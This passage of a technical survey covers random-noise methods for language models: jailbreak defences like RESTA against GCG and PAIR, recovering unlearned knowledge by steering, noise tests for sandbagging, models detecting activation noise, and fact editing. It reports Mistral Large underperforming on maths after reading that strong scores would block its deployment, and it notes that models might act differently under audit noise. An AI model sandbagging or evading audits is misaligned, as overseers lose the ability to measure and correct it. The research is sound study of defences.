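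This bound relies on Assumption 1 of the RNA paper, that the shift averages to zero and is spread equally in all directions. RMU's objective gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

A developer who can't afford repeated runs can still get a worst-case bound for a single noisy answer. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved that a shift of length α changes the probability of any answer by at most

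$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

With σ = 0.173, the bound is about 11 percentage points for a shift of length 0.05 and 47 points for one of length 0.22. It holds for every input, so it also limits how much an attacker can raise the average error rate, and calculating it requires no sampling. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues obtained a classifier with 82% accuracy on ordinary images and a guaranteed 45% under shifts of length 0.5.

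### The cost in accuracy

More noise buys a larger radius and loses accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, where the certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right with a radius at least as large as the one shown:

| Noise σ (best for that radius) | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
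| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These classifiers were also trained on noisy images. The theorem doesn't require this, but a network trained only on clean images may misclassify most noisy ones, which results in either a very stable wrong answer or no certificate.

*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that part of the loss is unavoidable. It proves that beyond a critical noise level, a classifier trained with noise can no longer fit every set of labels that it could fit without noise. Roughly, when two examples with different labels are close together compared with the noise, their noisy copies overlap and no classifier can get both entirely right. In the paper's experiments, smoothing was effective only with noisy training, which gave some robustness even on its own. Theorists are still working on the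 trade-off, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) tries to explain how a smoothed classifier could improve in both certified radius and accuracy on new data.

An unlearned model would probably need training with noise too. It seems safer to do this before or during unlearning, because further training afterward can bring removed knowledge back.

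### Smoothing a language model's embeddings

Smoothing is harder to apply to a language model that writes whole answers, because two noisy runs rarely produce the same paragraph and there is nothing to count. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, get round this by voting on one token at a time. Their method, RESTA, works as follows:

1. The system converts the prompt into embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.
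2. It makes ten copies and adds different noise to the user's part of each.
3. Each copy proposes a next token, and the most common proposal becomes the output.
4. The system appends that token to all the copies and repeats the vote for the first 20 tokens.
5. A single run without noise writes the rest.

The vote stops early because the opening usually decides whether a model refuses a harmful request.

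Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on prompts from three automated jailbreak methods. To measure the quality of ordinary answers, they used AlpacaEval, in which another model compares the answers with reference answers, and IFEval, which checks whether the model follows precise instructions such as a word count.

| Model and attack | Defence | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
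| Vicuna-13B, GCG | None | 61.5 | 47.0 | 94% |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 57.7 | 31.4 | 9% |
| | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 50.3 | 27.5 | 2% |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | None | 61.5 | 47.0 | 84% |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 60.5 | 44.4 | 50% |
| | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 50.3 | 27.5 | 30% |
| Vicuna-13B, random search | None | 61.5 | 47.0 | 96% |
| | RESTA | 59.2 | 34.8 | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B, random search | None | 51.0 | 38.3 | 69% |
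| | RESTA | 48.9 | 36.8 | 0% |

RESTA works best against GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens that noise can easily disrupt. It stops far fewer prompts from PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request in fluent language. Noise at σ = 0.8 lowers Vicuna's AlpacaEval score by only 4 points, but lowers its IFEval score by a third.

The success rates may make RESTA look slightly more effective than it is. The judge model saw only the response and decided whether it was safe, so an incoherent answer could count as a success for the defence.

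The σ values in the GCG and PAIR rows are for noise that changes each embedding's length but not its direction. Hase and colleagues hoped that keeping the direction would preserve the meaning. Ordinary Gaussian noise had a similar effect on GCG at a σ of only 0.01 to 0.04. These values are smaller mostly because they apply to each coordinate separately, and a σ of 0.04 in each of Vicuna's 5,120 coordinates produces a noise vector of length about 2.9.

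RESTA offers no certificate, and it doesn't seem well suited to an unlearned model. It votes on only the first 20 tokens, which is enough when the opening determines the rest of the response, as with a refusal. But RMU scrambles the representations of forget-set text wherever it appears, so when the vote ends and the model returns to the clean embeddings, a virus name in the question can disturb the rest of the answer as before. RESTA might still help on perturbed MMLU, where the whole answer is one letter, but its tests don't cover that case.

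Later work certifies language models against other kinds of disturbance. *CluCERT* (2025) randomly masks some words in a sentence and replaces them with similar ones, then takes the most common classification. The resulting certificate covers changes to a few words. This fits the forget-token problem better than a certificate based on distance in activation space, because nobody would have to measure how far a word moves a representation. But the certificate would have to cover arbitrary substitutions, since a virus name that replaces an algebra answer is not a near-synonym.

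*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that write text about images. The main obstacle is again the need for tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, and the paper derives scaling laws for how the radius and accuracy change with fewer samples. None of this work appears to include an unlearned model.

### Noise can weaken trained behaviour

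Smoothing assumes that the majority answer under noise is the one the developer wants. For behaviour added late in training, that may be wrong.

Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of models whose safety training had taught them to refuse harmful requests. The noise raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27% but left the models' reasoning largely intact. Refusal therefore seems more fragile than the models' underlying abilities.

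This is consistent with the results for RESTA. Hase and colleagues measured harmful output only on prompts designed to defeat the refusal, where noise can break the attack. A plain harmful request contains no attack to break, but noise can still damage the refusal. A developer who adds noise at run time should test both kinds of prompt.

Noise could bring back unlearned knowledge in the same way. In the closest test of this, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, 2026) translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into four more languages and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on them. They then made the models forget 1% of the authors, mainly with DPO.

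To undo the forgetting, Xiang and colleagues compared each model's activations before and after unlearning and extracted a single direction from the difference. Steering the activations along this direction recovered about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, without further training. Random Gaussian vectors recovered a little, but far less.

This is unsurprising because a random vector has little of its length along any given direction. If unlearning suppresses answers mainly by a push in one direction, random noise barely changes that push unless it is large enough to disrupt everything else. An attacker who can edit activations would do much better to find the direction and remove it, as Dang and colleagues did with their own unlearned models. They also tried reading answers directly from the last layer's activations and fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, but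 they don't seem to have tried random noise as a recovery method.

The risk probably varies between unlearning methods. A model unlearned with DPO gives a trained refusal, much like the refusals that Shahani and Scheutz weakened. After RMU, the later layers react less to noise added to forget-set text, so random noise would probably recover less. A direct test on WMDP would settle this and take little compute.

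### Noise as a test for hidden ability

If noise breaks suppression before it breaks knowledge, an auditor can use it to look for suppressed knowledge. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, did this for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. They added the noise to the weights rather than the activations, but the idea is the same. The noise is only a probe that the auditor discards afterwards, unlike the noise used to smooth over weights during unlearning.

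Their test starts with the model's ordinary accuracy b. They add Gaussian noise at about a hundred strengths, with five random seeds, and record the best accuracy m that any noisy copy reaches. The *improvement ratio* is m/b. For an honest model it should stay near 1, because damaging the weights rarely helps. The results on WMDP include:

| Model | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
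| Llama-3-8B, told to fail | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, told to fail | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium, told to fail | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, told to fail | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |

The password-locked model is the closest to an unlearned one because the suppression is in its weights. Training made it hide its knowledge of the WMDP questions unless the prompt contains a password, but adding noise still brought out suppressed knowledge.

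In another experiment, Mistral Large found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Nobody told it to underperform, but it scored only 66.6% on 30 problems. Two copies with added noise got all 30 right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project, reproduced the main effect on the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B with some random seeds.

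A high ratio doesn't always mean that noise has revealed knowledge. Phi-3-medium reached a ratio of 10.3 on a set of school science questions. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its accuracy before noise was added must have been below 10%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. To score that low, a model told to answer wrongly has to know the right answers. If noise only made it guess at random, the ratio would still be above 2.5. The mathematics results are stronger evidence, because guessing hardly ever solves those problems.

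An unlearned model has the opposite problem, since it usually scores close to chance before noise is added. Suppose all 500 noisy copies guess independently of each other. On a test of 100 four-option questions, we would expect the best copy to score about 38%, a ratio of 1.5, without any hidden knowledge. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, luck would produce a ratio of only about 1.15. An auditor should therefore use a large test and check the best noisy copy on questions that were not used to choose it.

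*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested noise on models that researchers had built to be harder to catch. Noise sometimes improved performance, but the effect was much weaker than in models prompted to sandbag, where the ratio was typically about 2. The test also failed to distinguish sandbagging from innocent underperformance, such as when a model needed a better prompt. Long tasks took a lot of compute, since each one has to run at many noise levels and with many seeds.

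Tice and colleagues did not test an unlearned model. If noise clearly improved such a model's score on WMDP, that would show that the knowledge was still there. A lack of improvement would be only weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, because a steering direction can recover answers that random noise does not. The noise test would be an easy first check before the more demanding test of a relearning attack.

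### Models can detect the noise

A test based on noise has a further weakness if the model can tell that noise is present. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (first posted in April 2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights. They applied either Gaussian noise or dropout to the activations for one sentence of a prompt, at every layer, then asked the model a multiple-choice question about the disturbance.

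In the first experiment, the prompt contained two sentences and the model had to identify which one was perturbed with noise. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. With strong enough noise, every model reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100%. To check whether the noise simply drew the models towards the perturbed sentence regardless of the question, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. The models still got at least 95% of these right over a range of noise strengths at which they could identify the perturbed sentence.

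In the second experiment, the models were given a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Without perturbation, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise level, most said yes at least 95.9% of the time, though Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma4-31B and Olmo3.1-32B did less well. The models seldom said yes to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise didn't make them agree with everything.

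Naming the disturbance was much harder. When Qwen3-32B had to choose between "dropout" and "noise", it identified even the strongest noise correctly only 14.5% of the time, because it nearly always chose dropout. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", it was correct 86.7% of the time. Its accuracy rose with the strength of both disturbances, which didn't happen with any of 50 pairs of unrelated labels. Most of the other models could learn the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt, and three exceeded 75% accuracy on average.

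The ability to locate a disturbance seems to come from ordinary pretraining, because Olmo's base model performed above chance before any fine-tuning. For most of the models, the researchers also ruled out the explanation that a model locates the disturbed sentence just because it looks less probable.

This means that a model could in principle behave differently when an auditor adds noise to test it. The experiments don't show that any model does so. They also disturbed only one sentence of the prompt, so the model could compare it with the clean text around it. Noise in all the weights, as in the sandbagging test, leaves nothing clean to compare with and may be harder to detect. If a system always runs with noise, the noise doesn't reveal that a test is under way.

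Fornasiere and colleagues are more concerned about training. A model that can detect dropout could learn to behave differently when dropout is on than when it is off. RNA avoids this problem because it never adds noise to the activations of the model being trained.

Models tolerate very different amounts of noise. Mistral-Small-24B began to fail the easy questions once the standard deviation (σ) passed 0.004, while Seed-OSS-36B tolerated 0.27. A σ chosen for one model could therefore have no effect on another or destroy its output, whether the noise is used for smoothing or auditing.

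Fornasiere and colleagues tested no unlearned models, but their first experiment would be easy to adapt. A researcher could show an RMU model two harmless sentences, one containing a virus name, add no noise, and ask which sentence was perturbed. If the RMU model chose the sentence with the virus name much more often than the original model did, the forget-token would be causing a disturbance that the model can report. Developers could then look for triggers by questioning the model, without access to its activations.

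## Noise in model editing

Methods that write a new fact into a model's weights usually work on the sentence used for the edit, but often fail when someone rephrases the question or doubts the answer. One remedy is to add random noise during the edit. *EvoEdit* (Cao, Ji et al., 2025) does this for long passages of text, and its performance drops by about two points without the noise. For a single linear layer, a short calculation gives the exact effect of the noise. There seems to be no published test of RNA on an edited model.

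### Writing a fact into a layer

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. The first part of the block turns a subject such as "Space Needle" into a vector k, the *key*. W turns the key into another vector, the *value* v = Wk, which carries what the model has stored about the Space Needle, such as its being in Seattle. To move it to Paris, an editor adds a matrix Δ so that the same key gives a new value v*:

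$$(W+\Delta)k=v^* .$$

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has four steps:

1. Find the layer. Meng and colleagues add strong Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, which spoils the answer, then restore one internal state at a time to see which brings the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, middle layers at the subject's last token matter most.
2. Compute the key. The model processes the subject after each of 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, and k is the average of the resulting keys.
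3. Find the value. An optimiser searches for a v* that makes the model answer "Paris" after those openings without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be.
4. Write the fact with

$$\Delta=\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

where C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from Wikipedia text.

The Gaussian noise in step 1 only helps to find the layer and leaves no trace in the edit. The random openings are a closer relative of noise injection, since they vary the input so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. But averaging the keys discards most of the variation. If the 50 keys are k_j and their average is k, then fitting them all separately would mean minimising

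$$\frac1{50}\sum_j\lVert(W+\Delta)k_j-v^*\rVert^2=\lVert(W+\Delta)k-v^*\rVert^2+\frac1{50}\sum_j\lVert(W+\Delta)(k_j-k)\rVert^2 .$$

ROME's write step uses only the first term on the right. It centres the edit on the average context and does not penalise variation in the output around that average.

### Rephrasing and doubt

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) compared their method, SAKE, with ROME on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. SAKE leaves the model's weights unchanged. It collects about 100 paraphrases of a fact, fits a linear map from the model's old final activations to the desired ones, and applies the map whenever a prompt is close enough to the paraphrases.

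The doubt tests use two prompts, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives their full wording. In the first, the user repeats the new answer with question marks, says it contradicts their understanding, and asks for the correct answer. The second contains the old fact, followed by a made-up apology in which the model agrees. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produces the new answer. The first two score columns cover 2,000 edits, and the others cover 150.

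| Model | Method | Edit sentence | Paraphrases | Objection | False apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.6 | 73.7 | 33.3 | 14.0 |
| | SAKE | 97.0 | 84.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 99.95 | 68.2 | 1.3 | 23.3 |
| | SAKE | 97.7 | 82.0 | 92.0 | 98.7 |

The paraphrase scores are more worrying than the doubt scores. A model that drops an answer when the user insists it is wrong may just tend to agree with users, and it might drop a fact from its original training as readily. Scialanga and colleagues list no doubt score for such facts, so their test can't distinguish a weak edit from a general tendency to agree.

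Rephrasing a prompt matters a lot even though the key depends mainly on the subject. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for edits that change several facts about one subject at once. The keys barely move when the wording changes, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, but the edit amplifies that small difference and shifts the layer's output by about 26.1 on average. They also added random noise to the new value and found that the model tolerates a shift of about 23.3 before its accuracy drops below a threshold such as 90%. For edits of a single fact, the tolerance was 92.9.

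They conclude that rephrasing pushes the output out of the safe zone. The comparison is suggestive, but rephrasing shifts the output in a particular direction, while they measured the tolerance with random shifts, which can do far less harm at the same length.

### Interference between edits

A second problem, interference, appears when a developer makes thousands of edits to the same model. It is a by-product of storing many facts in one matrix. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls it "superimposed noise", although nobody injects it and it need not be random.

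They write each edit as Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ. The vector βᵢ determines how strongly a key activates the edit, and αᵢ is the direction in which the edit then moves the output. For the subject of edit e, with key k_e, the interference is

$$\text{noise}_e=\Big\lVert\sum_i\Delta_ik_e\Big\rVert^2-\lVert\Delta_ek_e\rVert^2 .$$

It is zero if no other edit reacts to k_e. In practice, all of them react a little. Liu, Si and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 between the keys of two different subjects. Suppose, for illustration, that each earlier edit adds 4% of its shift to a new subject's output. If these additions all point the same way, 25 edits disturb the output as much as one whole edit would. If they point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of their number, so the same disturbance takes 625 edits.

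DeltaEdit is designed to keep the leaks in unrelated directions. When the interference at a new key exceeds a moving threshold, it makes the new α perpendicular to the main directions of the earlier edits. This removes the cross terms but not the leaks. Not every pair of edits can be perpendicular, because GPT-2 XL's representations have only 1,600 dimensions and the test used 3,000 edits.

The results are still good. The table compares DeltaEdit with AlphaEdit, explained below, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once. Each figure is the percentage of edits for which the new answer is the model's first choice after 3,000 edits on CounterFact.

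| Method | GPT-2 XL, edit sentence | GPT-2 XL, paraphrases | Llama-3-8B, edit sentence | Llama-3-8B, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 25.7 | 16.9 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 85.9 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 53.9 |
| DeltaEdit | 93.8 | 54.4 | 93.9 | 56.5 |

The DeltaEdit paper's text reports a 43.52% advantage over AlphaEdit on the edit sentences for Llama-3-8B, but the scores in its table work out to 22%, or 17 points. On that model, reducing interference helped the edit sentences much more than the paraphrases, so interference and failure on paraphrases seem to be at least partly separate problems.

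### AlphaEdit and exact preservation

MEMIT balances two errors, one on the new facts and one on the old. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove the trade-off for a chosen set of old facts. They stack the keys to be protected in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P onto the directions perpendicular to all of them. An edit of the form ΔP then satisfies

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0 ,$$

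so the layer's output for every protected key stays exactly the same, however large the edit is.

In practice, Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts on Wikipedia. That many keys have components in almost every direction, so they treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01, which makes the preservation approximate. The preservation also covers only the sampled keys and combinations of them. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the score on facts about closely related subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT.

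*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the published editing scores and then extended the experiments. It counted an edit as successful if the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a 50% success rate is no better than chance.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
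| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-J's recovery is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The collapse at 5,000 edits appears in all four models. General ability also declined, and Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

The damage can come much earlier. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan found a 99.8% success rate on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B after 2,000 edits, but that score measures whether the edits worked, not whether the model kept its other abilities.

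On Gemma-2-2B, AlphaEdit had a success rate of only 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a normalisation step after the feed-forward block, which rescales the block's output. AlphaEdit relies on a change to W adding a predictable amount to what later layers receive, which no longer holds when the output is rescaled.

### What noise does in one linear layer

Injected noise protects a region around a key, though less strictly than exact preservation protects the key itself. The following calculation is exact for a single linear layer, but it doesn't come from any of these papers.

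Take a key k that should keep its old value. Add noise ξ ~ 𝒩(0, σ²I) to the key and penalise the difference between the edited layer's output and the original layer's output for the same noisy key. The difference is Δ(k + ξ). Since ξ averages to zero, the cross term vanishes, and

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert(W+\Delta)(k+\xi)-W(k+\xi)\rVert^2=\lVert\Delta k\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where ‖Δ‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. The noise therefore penalises the size of the edit. This limits the edit's effect on every input x, protected or not, because ‖Δx‖ is at most ‖Δ‖_F·‖x‖.

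A layer with two inputs and two outputs illustrates the trade-off. The edit must shift the output for the key (1, 0) by (0, 2), while the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) should stay put. The first requirement fixes the first column of Δ. The top right entry is best left at zero, so one entry remains free:

$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The protected key's output moves by 1.2 + 0.8a. Exact preservation needs a = −1.5, and the smallest possible edit has a = 0. With noise, a has to minimise

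$$(1.2+0.8a)^2+\sigma^2(4+a^2),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=-\frac{0.96}{0.64+\sigma^2}.$$

For σ² = 0.36, a is −0.96. The third key in the table, (0.8, −0.6), represents an input that nobody thought to protect. The last column gives the average squared error on the protected key when noise of variance 0.36 is added to it.

| Edit | a | Size of Δ | Shift at (0.6, 0.8) | Shift at (0.8, −0.6) | Error under noise |
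|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact preservation | −1.5 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Noise, σ² = 0.36 | −0.96 | 2.22 | 0.43 | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| Smallest edit | 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.88 |

Exact preservation moves the unprotected key by 2.5, more than it moves the edited key. In general, a projected edit that still delivers its full shift is 1/sin θ times as large as the smallest possible edit, where θ is the angle between the edited key and the protected directions. That factor is 1.25 here and would be 5.8 at an angle of 10 degrees.

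Exact preservation works better when real keys are very close to the stored ones, but the edit chosen with noise works better once their spread around the stored keys exceeds about 0.37 in each coordinate, which is large for keys of length 1.

Noise can also weaken the edit. The example requires the edited key to receive its full shift. If the full shift is instead a goal weighed against the same penalty, the best edit for a single key of length 1 delivers only 1/(1 + σ²) of the shift, or about 74% at σ² = 0.36.

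For n protected keys, adding nσ² to each diagonal entry of the matrix that MEMIT inverts gives the same average result without drawing random numbers. AlphaEdit's formula already contains a similar term, which Fang and colleagues include for stability. Liu, Si and colleagues go further and replace the covariance C with the identity matrix, which keeps the size penalty but drops the protected keys. This reduced the output shift under rephrasing from about 26.1 to 17.4, below the measured tolerance. They argue that dropping the protected keys is safe because different subjects have nearly perpendicular keys. The two keys in the example are far from perpendicular, so dropping the protected one would move its output by more than half as much as the edit itself.

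The penalty depends on where the noise enters. In one linear layer, the average losses are:

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The old and new layers receive the same noisy key | ‖Δk‖² + σ²‖Δ‖_F² |
| Only the target is noisy, as in RNA | ‖Δk‖² + a constant |
| The key is noisy and the target v is fixed | ‖(W+Δ)k − v‖² + σ²‖W+Δ‖_F² |

RNA's arrangement does not limit the edit. The fixed-target version is the linear case of the penalty that input noise puts on a network's Jacobian, and it shrinks the old weights as well as the new ones. EvoEdit is closest to the fixed-target version.

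### EvoEdit

Cao, Ji and colleagues edit models with whole passages instead of single facts. Their benchmark has 16,835 counterfactual passages about things that change over time, such as where someone works. The passages average 142 words, and each comes with questions at four levels, from filling in a missing phrase to working out how long someone held a job.

For each passage, EvoEdit does the following:

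1. It converts the tokens into embeddings.
2. It adds an independent random number to every coordinate, drawn uniformly from a small interval around zero. The interval narrows with the square root of the passage's length, so the noise over the whole passage has about the same total size for short and long texts.
3. It trains the model to predict the passage's tokens from the noisy embeddings.
4. It estimates how much each weight matrix contributes to the new knowledge. For the most important ones, it blends the new weights with those from before the latest edit and those of the original model.

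The noise is meant to work like a cheap supply of paraphrases. The fourth step is there to prevent forgetting and involves no noise.

Cao, Ji and colleagues score answers with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. After 2,000 edits, the averages over the four levels were:

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | AlphaEdit | EvoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 37.5 | 60.4 | 19.1 | 64.9 |
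| Llama-2 | 35.6 | 64.1 | 4.6 | 69.9 |
| GPT-J | 29.5 | 53.1 | 12.9 | 60.9 |
| GPT-2 | 19.6 | 56.3 | 9.1 | 47.5 |

The comparison with AlphaEdit is not very informative, because AlphaEdit needs facts as subject-relation-object triples, and the automatic tool that extracted them from the passages lost much of the content. Ordinary fine-tuning is a better baseline. EvoEdit scores 4 to 8 points higher than fine-tuning on three models and 9 points lower on GPT-2.

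If the noise acts like paraphrasing, it should help more with reworded questions than with filling in missing phrases from the original text. On Llama-3, EvoEdit's lead over fine-tuning is indeed larger on reworded questions (5.9 points) than on missing phrases (0.5 points). The order reverses on Llama-2 (5.1 and 7.9 points) and GPT-J (2.4 and 21.9 points). These figures also include the effect of blending the weights.

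In the ablation, removing only the noise lowered BLEU from 88.9 to 87.5 after 100 edits, from 88.7 to 86.4 after 500, and from 87.4 to 85.3 after 2,500. Removing only the blending lowered it by 0.8 to 1.5 points. So the noise seems to help the model learn new passages, and the gain doesn't fade as edits accumulate.

The size of the gain is hard to compare with the main results. The ablation's base model isn't named, and its scores of 85 to 89 are far above any in the main comparison, where EvoEdit never exceeds 71.2. The ablation scores have no error estimates, though the noise improved them at all six edit counts.

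The ablation does not test whether noise reduces damage to other knowledge, which is the effect one would expect from the linear calculation. Cao, Ji and colleagues measured how well the model retained earlier passages after 2,500 edits, but in that test they removed only the blending. BLEU was between 37 and 42 with blending and between 34 and 38 without it. Running the same test without the noise would show whether noise reduces interference or only improves learning.

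### Noise in the hidden states, and RNA

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, inject noise deeper in the network. Their method, RILKE, freezes the model and trains a small module for each edit to adjust the hidden state at one layer. They assume a paraphrase's hidden state lies in a small ball around the original prompt's. During training, they add Gaussian noise to the hidden state, run the edited model with and without the noise, and penalise the KL divergence between the two output distributions.

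This method targets rephrasing more directly than EvoEdit does, because the penalty measures how much the edited answer changes. The penalty can't shrink the old weights, which stay frozen. But the noise spreads over all directions, while paraphrases probably move the hidden state along only a few. Measured shifts from real paraphrases would be a better source of noise, if a developer can collect enough of them.

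RNA has no obvious use in ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Dang and colleagues designed it for unlearning runs that repeatedly compare a model with a frozen copy, whereas these editors solve for the weight change Δ in one calculation. Adding zero-mean noise to the protected values in that calculation would leave the average Δ unchanged but add a random error to each edit. RNA would fit more naturally into editing by fine-tuning with a retain term on unrelated text.

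Edited models could well have the problem that RNA addresses. A ROME edit responds to its subject's key wherever the name appears, even in a question about something else. To test this, a researcher could edit the Space Needle's location in a model, build a version of perturbed MMLU with "Space Needle" as the inserted term, and compare the model's scores before and after the edit. If accuracy fell, the researcher could use the same questions to compare RNA with a plain penalty on the size of Δ, which needs no random draws.
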